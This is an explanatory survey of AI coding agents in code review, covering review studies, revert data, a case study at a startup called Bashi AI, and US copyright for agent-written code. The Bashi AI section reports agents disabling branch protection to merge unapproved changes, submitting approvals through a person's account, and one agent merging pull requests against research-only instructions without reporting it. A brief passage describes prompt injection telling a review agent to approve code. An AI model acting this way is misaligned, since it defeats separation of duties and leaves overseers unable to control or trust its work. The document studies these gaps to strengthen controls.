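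The company set no limits on AI spending and strongly encouraged AI use, so other companies may see a slower change. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was the company's decision rather than a gradual loss of attention.

### Why review counts and merge rates are hard to interpret

Researchers have more data on public repositories, but the data omit much of what reviewers do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents' and people's pull requests fared in the same repositories. It uses repositories from the AIDev collection with at least 100 stars, a sign of popularity.

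| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of those, reviewed by agents alone | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed by people alone | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed by both | 34.29% | 21.86% |

Together, the first two percentages mean that agents alone reviewed about 41% of all the agents' pull requests. But people helped review about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. Their comments on the two groups differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

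Duma and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed only if someone left a comment. This would miss much of the review at the company that He and colleagues studied, where about half of all pull requests had a human approval without comment. Duma and colleagues also count a comment such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review, and they didn't adjust for the size of the changes. In their wider sample of 33,596 agent pull requests, which includes repositories without matching human pull requests, only 38.62% had a recorded review. The choice of repositories therefore affects the result much more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

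Chowdhury and colleagues used the same collection to ask whether pull requests merge more often after human review. Among pull requests with review comments but no formal approval or rejection, people merged 45.20% of those that only agents had reviewed (127 of 281) and 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed (804 of 1,176). They conclude that review agents shouldn't replace human reviewers.

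The gap could exist even if both kinds of review were equally good, because people choose which pull requests to read. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests its maintainers want and 100 they don't, and merges 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. If people comment on 80 of the wanted ones and 20 of the others, 65% of the pull requests with human comments merge. Agents alone comment on the remaining 100, and 35% of those merge. The reviews have no effect in this example, but the gap is wider than the one Chowdhury and colleagues found.

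A lower merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop faulty code. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to explain the lower rate by examining the 98 pull requests that people closed without merging after only agents had reviewed them. In 60.2% of these, fewer than about a third of the comments raised an important problem. They didn't analyze the comments on merged pull requests, so it's unclear whether unhelpful comments were more common on the unmerged ones. They also counted security scanners as review agents, and one scanner accounted for 36 of the 98.

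Neither study checked whether the merged code worked. Duma and colleagues measured who took part in review, and Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often a merge followed. To find out which kind of review is better, researchers could randomly assign similar changes to human or agent review, plant known faults in some of them, and count how many faults reach the main branch.

#### Whether people are reviewing more or less

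Findings from other studies differ on whether people are becoming less careful. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues tracked agents' pull requests in public repositories. Among merged requests, the share that no person had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's code, about 14%, in early 2026. The trend was the opposite at the company that He and colleagues studied, possibly because it started with a great deal of review of agents' code, while many public projects started with little.

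A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reviews the result could count as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's. They report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who started the agent. The equivalent figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

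*On Autopilot?* (2026) uses a stricter measure that excludes reviews by the contributor who opened the pull request. It found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, though some of these contributors may have read every line themselves.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active developers may account for most of it. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every type of pull request. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or they may have reserved their comments for serious problems while software handled the rest.

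Merge speed is equally ambiguous. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests in public repositories merge faster on average than people's, yet those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. One suggested reason they merge faster is that agents get smaller, better-defined tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests were slower, but that comparison adjusted for the author and the size of the change.

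### Monperrus's case for replacing human review

Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents should take over most mandatory code review. He makes three claims:

- Review is supposed to find faults, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. Agents can now do all of this at least as well as people, and more cheaply.
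- It is "a dead end" to have agents write code and people review it. A person reading a diff can't reliably spot subtle faults, so she approves it because it looks right and passes its tests. Reviewers also can't keep up as agents write more.
- As review agents improve, they leave fewer faults for people to find, but a person's time costs as much as before. For routine changes, Monperrus believes human review already costs more than it is worth.

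The third claim depends on whether human review is worth its cost. It is when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault the agents missed, *L* is the loss this prevents and *C* is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a review costs $25. If a fault would cost $5,000, review pays for itself when it catches at least one per 200 changes. If a fault in payments code would cost $500,000, one per 20,000 is enough. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on the change, as Monperrus accepts. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

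His position is thus closer to review by risk than his title suggests. It differs from current practice at many companies mainly in how much he considers routine. He would let agents approve most new features, bug fixes and updates without human involvement.

Monperrus relies on existing evidence, including studies in which human reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom found deep faults in logic. He also cites SWE-bench, a test in which agents now fix a large majority of real problems reported on GitHub. But an agent that can fix a reported bug won't necessarily notice an unreported one. The studies of review bots also count against his first claim, although AIDev's agent pull requests end in July 2025 and the tools may have improved since.

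At the company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment increased, which fits his prediction that review becomes a formality. The extra comments on AI-authored code fit that prediction less well.

#### Shared blind spots

Like a monitor, a review agent may share the coding agent's blind spots if both use the same model. Monperrus raises this objection himself and suggests using several different models, with specialised ones for security. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss different faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If the second instead misses half of the faults the first missed, both miss 10%.

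A company could measure how much the models' blind spots overlap by planting known faults and recording which models find them. The test should include human reviewers, since people can share blind spots too. A person who misses more faults than an agent may still be useful if she catches the ones that agents consistently miss.

Review agents, unlike people, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an attacker could put a comment in the code that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. Adding more agents helps only if the same text doesn't mislead all of them.

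#### Missing context

A change can be correct in isolation and still be wrong for the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example in which an agent edited the documentation for a function. A reviewer pointed out that the project more commonly used a different version of that function, which was in a file the agent hadn't touched.

Farrag searched 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing code outside the change, and 6.5% of the comments contained one. The true share is probably higher, because his method misses many references. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the project's number of code files. For example, if 5% of comments in a 300-file project mentioned outside code, about 6.6% would in a 3,000-file project.

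These results show that reviewers use knowledge of the wider project, but not that only people can. Pull requests by people had a similar pattern, and an agent can search an entire repository faster than a person. Monperrus points out that an agent can consider the full files, tests and history together. The more serious problem is that agents lack knowledge nobody has written down, such as a promise to a customer or the reason a team abandoned an earlier design. A company can put some of this in instruction files, but only after someone realises that the agents need it.

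Monperrus answers a related objection by saying that teams should protect their architecture through design documents and separate architecture reviews. That is reasonable for large decisions, but a series of small changes that agents approve one at a time could gradually depart from the design without triggering such a review.

#### Loss of understanding

Code review also teaches people how their software works. If agents write and review most changes, a company may find during an outage that none of its engineers knows the relevant code. Monperrus suggests that agents can explain each change when it merges, more thoroughly than a busy colleague would. But engineers have to read these explanations to benefit from them, and they have more reason to read carefully when they must decide whether to approve the code.

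He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and recommends pair programming and mentoring in its place. Both take engineers' time, so they would use up some of the savings from dropping review.

Agarwal and colleagues examined how developers see these risks. They used a model to label 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from the results by hand. They conclude that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises review. Their sources are opinions, often from enthusiasts and vendors, so the theory is better for suggesting experiments than for settling the dispute.

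*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Reviewers wanted AI-written code to have a limited scope, a reason for the change, testing beyond CI, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it merged. They didn't reject AI-written code on principle. If these things are missing, the reviewer has to do the work, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". A company could reduce this burden without reducing human review by requiring whoever starts an agent to supply this information.

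### Reverts, churn and security flaws

Whoever reviews the code, how well it works after the merge matters most. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed changes in public repositories for 90 days. It started with 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, 33,596 opened by five commercial agents and 4,027 by people. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means reverts were less common than for people's code.

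| Who wrote the change | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% | |
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people, and they differed in opposite directions. This is good evidence against treating all agents' code as equally reliable, but weaker evidence that Codex wrote better code than Devin, because users may have given Codex easier tasks. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the same repositories as the human ones, and Duma and colleagues' figures show how much repositories can differ.

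Kraishan's method of detecting reverts adds some uncertainty. For each merged change, he searched the messages of later commits to the file it had altered most, looking for signs of a revert. He could therefore miss a fault that someone fixed by rewriting the code. He could also count a revert of someone else's change to the same file, which is more likely in files that many people edit.

Kraishan measured churn, the amount of later work on the code, by counting follow-up commits to the changed file for every 100 lines in the original change. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Most of this gap could come from the size of the changes. Three later commits would give a score of 5.8 for a 52-line change but only 0.6 for a 495-line one, even if both needed the same amount of repair. Without the adjustment for size, Claude Code's files had only slightly fewer later commits than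 people's.

To check for security problems, Kraishan searched the added lines for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests that he could analyze and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, but its changes were much larger, which gave it more chances to match a pattern. Such a search can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the code, and it misses many serious flaws, such as failing to check who may view a customer's records.

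All these pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before Cursor's current virtual machines and the models that now write most code at companies such as Anthropic. The results may understate how well current agents perform, but they may also make current practice look better than it is, since people now give agents larger tasks.

He and colleagues have later data, though from one company. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of its pull requests as AI use grew. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results make a sudden drop in quality unlikely. But the researchers had no data on production incidents or on how easy the code was to maintain, and the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-authored.

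A steady or falling revert rate can still mean more work for the people who keep the software running. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Outages can increase in the same way. If 1 merge in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that goes from 1,000 merges a month to 3,100 will go from one outage a month to about three, even though its code is no worse. To keep outages constant, it would have to cut the failure rate by about two thirds.

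Some problems take longer than 90 days to appear. He and colleagues cite their own earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, in which development sped up briefly but the code became more complex over the long term. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Both results could be right, because the experiment tested whether people could work with the code, while the Cursor study followed what happened as more of it accumulated.

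## Who approved a change when agents use people's accounts

When a merge causes an outage, a company needs to know who approved the change. Customers and auditors may also ask before anything has gone wrong. GitHub shows which account approved the change, but an agent may have been using that account.

### Why auditors accept a second account as evidence

Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change may not be its only approver. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) helps publish a manual for auditing federal computer systems. According to GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), no individual should control every critical stage of a process, and each person's work should act as a check on someone else's. For software, the stages to divide include authorizing, programming, testing and deploying a change.

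Private companies often face a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how they protect customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria and notes that applying them "requires judgment" (AICPA, 2020). Under CC8.1, the criterion for changes, a company should authorize, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji points out in *Who Approved This?* (2026) that CC8.1 doesn't require two people to review each change. A company can choose to offer approvals from a second account as evidence.

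GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when, so an auditor can check these details for every merge without interviewing anyone. But unless each account belongs to one person and no other person or agent uses it, these records don't show that a second person approved the change. Even if that condition holds, the person may have approved the change without reading the code.

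### What an agent can do through a person's account

Suppose Ana's agent writes a change and opens a pull request through her account, and Ben's agent reviews and approves it through his. GitHub then shows that Ana proposed the change and Ben approved it. This satisfies a rule requiring approval from a second account, although neither of them may have looked at the code.

Cursor's cloud agents could produce a similar result with only one person's account, because automations can open pull requests under their creator's name but approve them as "cursor". This approval would satisfy a rule that only required a second account.

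Agents can also inherit a person's power to change live systems. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, when a change interrupted a service that shows customers their costs. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. Either explanation supports limiting the permissions an agent inherits. AWS has since required "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack notes that it didn't specify who counts as a peer.

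### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers' financial documents. Adam Manji, its technical lead, works with two software engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents.

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at the same time. One coordinated the work and merged pull requests, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. The sessions had no GitHub accounts of their own and all used his, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules. They ran on his own machine, not in the cloud, but the same problem can arise wherever an agent runs.

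Manji studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and associated 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 had an agent's mark. The other 428 were unmarked but came from his account, and he counted them because agents opened nearly all pull requests from that account. Where transcripts survived, they showed that an agent opened 330 of 342 such pull requests. Of the 129 pull requests not associated with agents, 63 came from a dependency bot and 66 unmarked ones came from the engineers' accounts. The engineers also used agents, so agents may have helped write some of those 66.

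From 3 October, branch protection applied to everyone without interruption. A change could enter the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required test had passed. Under this rule, 263 pull requests merged, not counting the dependency bot's, and all met it. The table shows whose approvals they relied on.

| Valid approval came from | Pull request opened from | Merges |
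|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account | 71 |

Of the 71 merges in the last row, 57 also had marks showing that an agent had worked on the code. In those 57, agents helped both write and approve the change, but GitHub's record made it look as if two people had agreed on it.

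Manji had intended agents to submit these approvals. An agent reviewed each engineer's pull request, checked that the tests had passed on the current version, and approved it through Manji's account. He made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were his, so nobody can tell how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept.

Ordinary sampling wouldn't uncover the problem. If an auditor picked 25 of the 263 merges at random, agents would probably have submitted the approvals for about seven, but all 25 would look correct.

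The engineers' approvals are better evidence of a human decision, but Manji didn't have the transcripts from their machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post the review. This engineer gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other gave it 4.

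An approval can also fail to reflect a reviewer's conditions. Just after the study period, the first engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", that someone fix a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged before anyone made the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead, which would have withheld approval.

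### Checking the exact version that merged

Manji didn't assume that GitHub had enforced the rule. He recomputed the result for every merge from GitHub's stored records, using this procedure:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request, which is the version that merged.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit from an account other than the author's. The reviewer must have given it before the merge, must not have replaced it with a later review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
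3. Find every run of the required test on that commit that started before the merge, and take the one that started last. It must have passed and finished before the merge.
4. Accept the merge only if it meets both conditions.

Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request at 10:00. The author pushes another commit at 10:05, and the test passes on the new version at 10:15. A merge at 10:20 fails the check because the approval covers only the old version. If the reviewer approves the new version at 10:18, the merge passes. A merge at 10:12 would fail regardless of approval because the test would still be running.

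| Period in 2026 | Merges, without the dependency bot | Passed the check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September, setup | 391 | 103 | 26% |
| 28 September to 2 October, rule in force with exceptions | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| 3 to 16 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 98% |
| 3 to 16 October, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 100% |

In the setup period, the required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. But 264 merges had no approval from another account, and 22 more had approval only for an earlier version.

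Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had replaced the approved version. New work caused 26 of the dismissals. In the other 80 cases, a person or an agent had updated the branch from the main branch or rewritten its history. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they merged. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort", so the second approval may add little scrutiny even though it makes the record more precise.

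The check needs about a thousand requests to GitHub for 786 pull requests, so a company could run it regularly. It is most useful for finding merges that branch protection missed. It doesn't distinguish a person from an agent using that person's account, and all 71 approvals in question pass it.

### How merges got past the rule

Some merges failed Manji's check because agents had switched off the rule, some because a script misread the tests, and some because they went into branches that the rule didn't cover.

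#### Agents suspended enforcement

On 25 September, an agent extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another agent removed the extension. That agent and the agents it had started merged nine pull requests without approval before it restored the extension. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later.

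From 30 September, during urgent security repairs, scripts suspended the rule for administrators before individual merges and restored it afterwards. The team had recorded an emergency exception for this work. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into the main or production branch lacked the required evidence. Thirteen of them later received an approval, and four never did.

Agents made every change to branch protection in the transcripts. They could do this because the account they used for approvals also had administrator rights. An auditor who looked only at the current settings would see that branch protection was on and miss the periods when it had been off.

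Written instructions were a weak substitute for technical limits. On 19 August, Manji told an agent to do research and take no other action, but it merged two pull requests and opened another. The agent didn't report this, and he found out through a routine query. He later wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents, but no technical control enforced 35 of them.

#### A script misread the test result

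On 1 October, a merge script recorded four pull requests as having passed their tests when they hadn't. An agent had rerun a failed job, and the script then read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required test. Three had failed a test before the merge, and no test had started in time for the fourth.

Branch protection would normally have caught the mistake, but the team had suspended it for the security repairs. The fault in the code may have been minor, since the failing test depended on the date and also failed on the main branch that day. For an audit, the more serious problem was that the company's own log recorded the tests as passing. The corrected script checks the result of the required test on the exact version it is about to merge.

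#### Agents merged into unprotected branches

Bashi AI's agents often divided a large change into a stack, a series of pull requests that each build on the one below. Only the bottom pull request goes directly into the main branch. On 14 October, one engineer approved all eight pull requests in a stack, and an agent then took 58 seconds to merge the upper seven into the branches below them.

Each merge changed the branch below, so the approval of the next pull request no longer matched its contents. Six of the seven pull requests merged with outdated approvals, before the required test had started on their new versions. GitHub didn't block them because branch protection covered only the main and production branches. All six later passed the test.

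The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, still had to enter the main branch through the bottom pull request. GitHub dismissed the earlier approval of that pull request, the engineer approved the combined version, and the test passed before the merge. The agent therefore broke no company rule, and reviewing only the final combination can be reasonable. But the history lists seven quick merges under Manji's name, and the last approval doesn't show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as its parts.

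### Limits of the Bashi AI study

The study covers three people and one repository, with two weeks of uninterrupted enforcement, so it can't show how common such approvals are at other companies. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. He also managed the two engineers who answered his questions, so they may have been reluctant to criticize the process. He used Claude to help analyze the data and write the paper.

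Some of the evidence is incomplete. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and the remaining transcripts wouldn't show changes that someone made to the protection settings on GitHub's website. Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log, so Manji also relied on a change log that agents had helped write and that contained the four false test results.

The central finding is stronger than these limits suggest, because Manji identified the approvals agents had submitted by matching commands in the transcripts to events on GitHub. A hand check confirmed all 15 approvals he sampled. He also had little incentive to reveal a weakness in his own company's controls. However, the transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the matching.

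### Who starts and who merges in public repositories

Research on public repositories suggests that agents rarely authorize merges, but researchers have to infer this from account names. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 pull requests associated with five coding tools. They treated the account behind the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the pull request as the approver. They sorted the pull requests into six groups, based on whether a person or an agent started the request and whether a person merged it, an agent merged it, or it closed without merging.

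Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests for Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, while people appeared to start at least 95.6% of those for OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan conclude that developers use the first three more like collaborators and the other two more like assistants.

Some of that difference may come from the accounts the tools use. The researchers counted an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a term such as "copilot" or "claude". An agent that committed code through a developer's ordinary account would count as a person. This method would have counted Manji's agents at Bashi AI as people.

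Only 54 of the merges, or 0.24%, came from accounts that the researchers classified as agents, mostly general automation bots. In 33 of these cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it, and the other 21 had no recorded review. Chung and Hassan note that a person could have set up automatic merging for those 21, so the log shows which account merged a change but not who decided to merge it.

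Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as the upper limit on merges that agents controlled by themselves, or 0.07% of all the pull requests. That limit holds only if people were using every account that looked human. Between 28 September and 16 October, Manji's account made 317 of Bashi AI's 332 merges, excluding the dependency bot's, and transcripts link agents to at least 286 of them. Their method would have counted all 317 as human approvals.

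Their data is also old for this subject. More than 90% of the pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025, before GitHub let its review agent give approvals that count.

### GitHub's rules for its own agents

GitHub treats a developer who asks its Copilot cloud agent for a change somewhat like the author of that change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval doesn't count toward the number of approvals a repository requires, so someone else must also approve. GitHub made clear in an earlier version of its documentation that the rule applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request.

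GitHub's rule is the safer choice for separation of duties. Although the developer who started the agent didn't write the code, she chose the task, may have guided the agent and probably wants the result to merge. The rule could affect many changes, since she is often the only person who examines the agent's work.

The rule covers Copilot but not every other agent. If the only check is that the approver isn't the author, a developer could request a change from a Cursor cloud agent and then give the only required approval herself. This particular problem doesn't arise when the agent works through her own account, because GitHub treats her as the author and doesn't count her approval.

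In September 2026, GitHub also began to let an approval from Copilot's review agent count toward the number a repository requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. When the setting is off, Copilot's review still includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this doesn't count toward the required number.

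Enterprise administrators can keep the setting off everywhere or let each organization decide. Organization and repository administrators can turn it on. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, for example allowing them for documentation but not for payments code. This lets a company match review to risk, if it has divided its files sensibly.

GitHub (2026) had expanded Copilot's automatic reviews a few days earlier to include pull requests from bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. Its announcement about approvals lists no exception for code that Copilot wrote. If there is no exception, one Copilot product could write a change and another could approve it, which would be enough in a repository that requires one approval. The cloud agent can't merge its own pull request, but the person or program that merges it wouldn't need to have read the code.

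Approval under Copilot's name is still better for an audit than approval through a person's account, because an auditor can see that software approved the change and ask whether company policy permits that. An auditor reading GitHub's record at Bashi AI would have had no reason to ask.

### Remedies and what each leaves open

Giving every agent its own identity would make its actions visible. Cloud agents make this easier, because a developer doesn't have to put her GitHub login on the agent's machine. But on GitHub, an identity that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Unless a company changes its approval rule, one agent could use its own identity to approve another's work.

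A company can address this by requiring approval from named people. GitHub lets a repository list "code owners" for its files and require one of them to approve a change. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. The named people must keep their credentials away from agents, or the record again won't show whether a person or an agent approved the change. The company should also define what an approval means, since it could mean that the person read every line or that they checked the agent's findings.

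GitHub can also require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. This prevents a reviewer from adding code to a colleague's pull request and then approving her own addition. The rule might have blocked some of Bashi AI's 71 merges, because Manji's account had updated the branch before approving the change. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs approval. The rule wouldn't help if agents controlled both the account that pushed and the account that approved.

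Agents' accounts shouldn't have permission to change branch protection. GAO recommends dividing people's duties in a similar way, so that those who manage access controls don't also manage the applications, and system administrators don't review the logs. A small company could reserve a separate administrator account for a person and keep its password off every machine where agents run. That person could still suspend branch protection in an emergency, so the company needs to record each change to it and the reason.

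Protected settings help only on the branches they cover. GitHub can also apply rules to working branches, which would have blocked the six merges with outdated approvals on 14 October. However, each change to a lower branch would then require another approval and test. A company that wants faster merges could instead protect only the main branch and state that earlier merges don't count as audit evidence.

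These measures still don't record who made the decision. Manji proposes linking each action to the agent session that submitted it and to the decision behind it. An agent could write "Manji approved this" in a comment, so the decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use. For example, the company could require the person to confirm each approval by touching a physical security key. This would be good evidence that a person took part, but not that she had read the change.

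JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, proposes a fuller record in *Agentic process evidence*. When someone commits a change, a program collects the logs of every agent session that affected it and stores them beyond the agents' reach. It then signs a statement that links the logs to the commit and names an accountable owner. The statement may optionally list human reviewers. Before deployment, other software can reject a change whose statement is missing or altered.

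The signature shows who or what produced the statement and whether anyone has altered it since. JFrog acknowledges that the signature doesn't show that the statement is complete or true. If the program listed Manji as the reviewer because his account had given the approval, the signature would protect a false record. JFrog describes the design but doesn't report using it.

### What to tell an auditor

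An auditor would probably concentrate on changes that reached customers. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges with approvals submitted by an agent had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to read those approvals as the technical lead's. He proposes that Bashi AI disclose the practice in the system description it gives the auditor, along with a record that someone with authority made each decision. The company can't reliably create that record for the earlier merges.

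GAO accepts that small organizations can't always divide duties, and suggests alternatives such as a supervisor's review or later monitoring of the records. Auditors would then check that the organization had approved and documented the exception and that the alternative worked. This guidance is for federal audits, so a SOC 2 auditor doesn't have to follow it. But if agents approve some changes at a three-person company and a person checks a sample each week, saying so would be more accurate than presenting every approval as a second person's decision.

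Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. He planned, before the audit, to give the agents their own identities and require approval from named people. No auditor had yet assessed the approvals.

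## Ownership and liability for code no person wrote

A company may know exactly who approved a change and still not own the code the way it owns an employee's work. Ownership and liability are separate legal questions, so an agent's code can have no copyright owner while the company that runs it is liable for all the damage it causes.

### Why US copyright requires a human author

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work. In the United States it arises automatically for original works, including computer programs, but only if a person is the author.

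Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by trying to register an image made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he told the US Copyright Office that the machine was the sole author and he was only the owner. The Office refused to register the image, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter. The court held that the Copyright Act makes "humanity a necessary condition for authorship" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place but, as Mondaq notes, didn't resolve every question about AI-generated content.

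How much a person has to contribute is an open question. Thaler claimed no part in making the image, whereas a developer who writes a detailed request for a coding agent has contributed something. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), which courts don't have to follow, concludes that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system decides how to express them. The Office cites S.O.S. v. Payday, a 1989 software case in which the court rejected an authorship claim from a party that had commissioned a program. The court compared supplying the idea for a program to supplying the disk that stores it.

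In the Office's view, a user doesn't become an author by sending more prompts, which only "re-rolls" the dice, or by accepting the result. A developer who sends an agent twelve messages and then approves its pull request is therefore probably not the author of the code.

Legal scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. This argument isn't necessarily stronger for code than for images. A specification and a set of tests can constrain a program tightly, but they mostly constrain what it does, and US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. Two programs can pass the same tests with entirely different code. To claim authorship under the Office's approach, the developer would need to control how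 the code expresses the solution.

### What counts as a human contribution

The table applies the Office's principles to pull requests. The Office's examples are mostly images, and Thaler's case also concerned an image, so a court could reach different conclusions about code.

| What the person did | Example | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote only the request | She asks for a new linter label and the agent writes the code | No copyright in the code |
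| Chose a result | She picks the best of three drafts from an agent | The choice adds no copyright |
| Supplied her own code | She pastes in a function, and it remains recognizable in the result | Copyright in her function |
| Edited the result | She reorganizes and rewrites part of the agent's code | Copyright in her changes, if they are creative enough |
| Arranged many pieces | She combines agent-written parts into a larger program | Possible copyright in the arrangement, but not in the parts |
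| Used AI as an aid | She runs an AI error checker on code she wrote | Copyright unaffected |

The Office took the same approach to a comic book that combined a person's text with AI-generated images. It registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images. It also says selecting and arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough for copyright protection, so putting two agent-written functions in one file probably wouldn't qualify.

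A merged change from Stripe's Minions, with no human-written code, probably has no US copyright of its own. If people wrote 20 lines of a 200-line pull request and an agent wrote the rest, copyright could cover the 20 lines, if they show some creativity, and perhaps the arrangement, but not the other 180. Correcting "Found 1 errors" to "Found 1 error" would count as a human edit when measuring the autonomous share, but it almost certainly wouldn't create a copyright.

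Copyright can still protect the program as a whole. The Office gives the example of a film that is copyrighted even if its AI-generated special effects alone are not. The same reasoning should protect a large codebase that people mostly wrote, but a competitor could be free to copy the agent-written parts. If agents write most of the new code for several years, the protected parts may become a small share of the program.

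US law normally treats an employer as the author of code its employees write at work, under a rule for "works made for hire". The US Copyright Office says AI systems can't produce such works because they aren't authors and can't enter into binding contracts.

Companies also need to know which parts people wrote when they register copyright in their software, a step that helps them enforce their rights in court. An applicant must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than minimal and describe what the human author contributed. A company that has squashed its commits and deleted its transcripts may struggle to do this accurately.

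### Different rules in the UK and China

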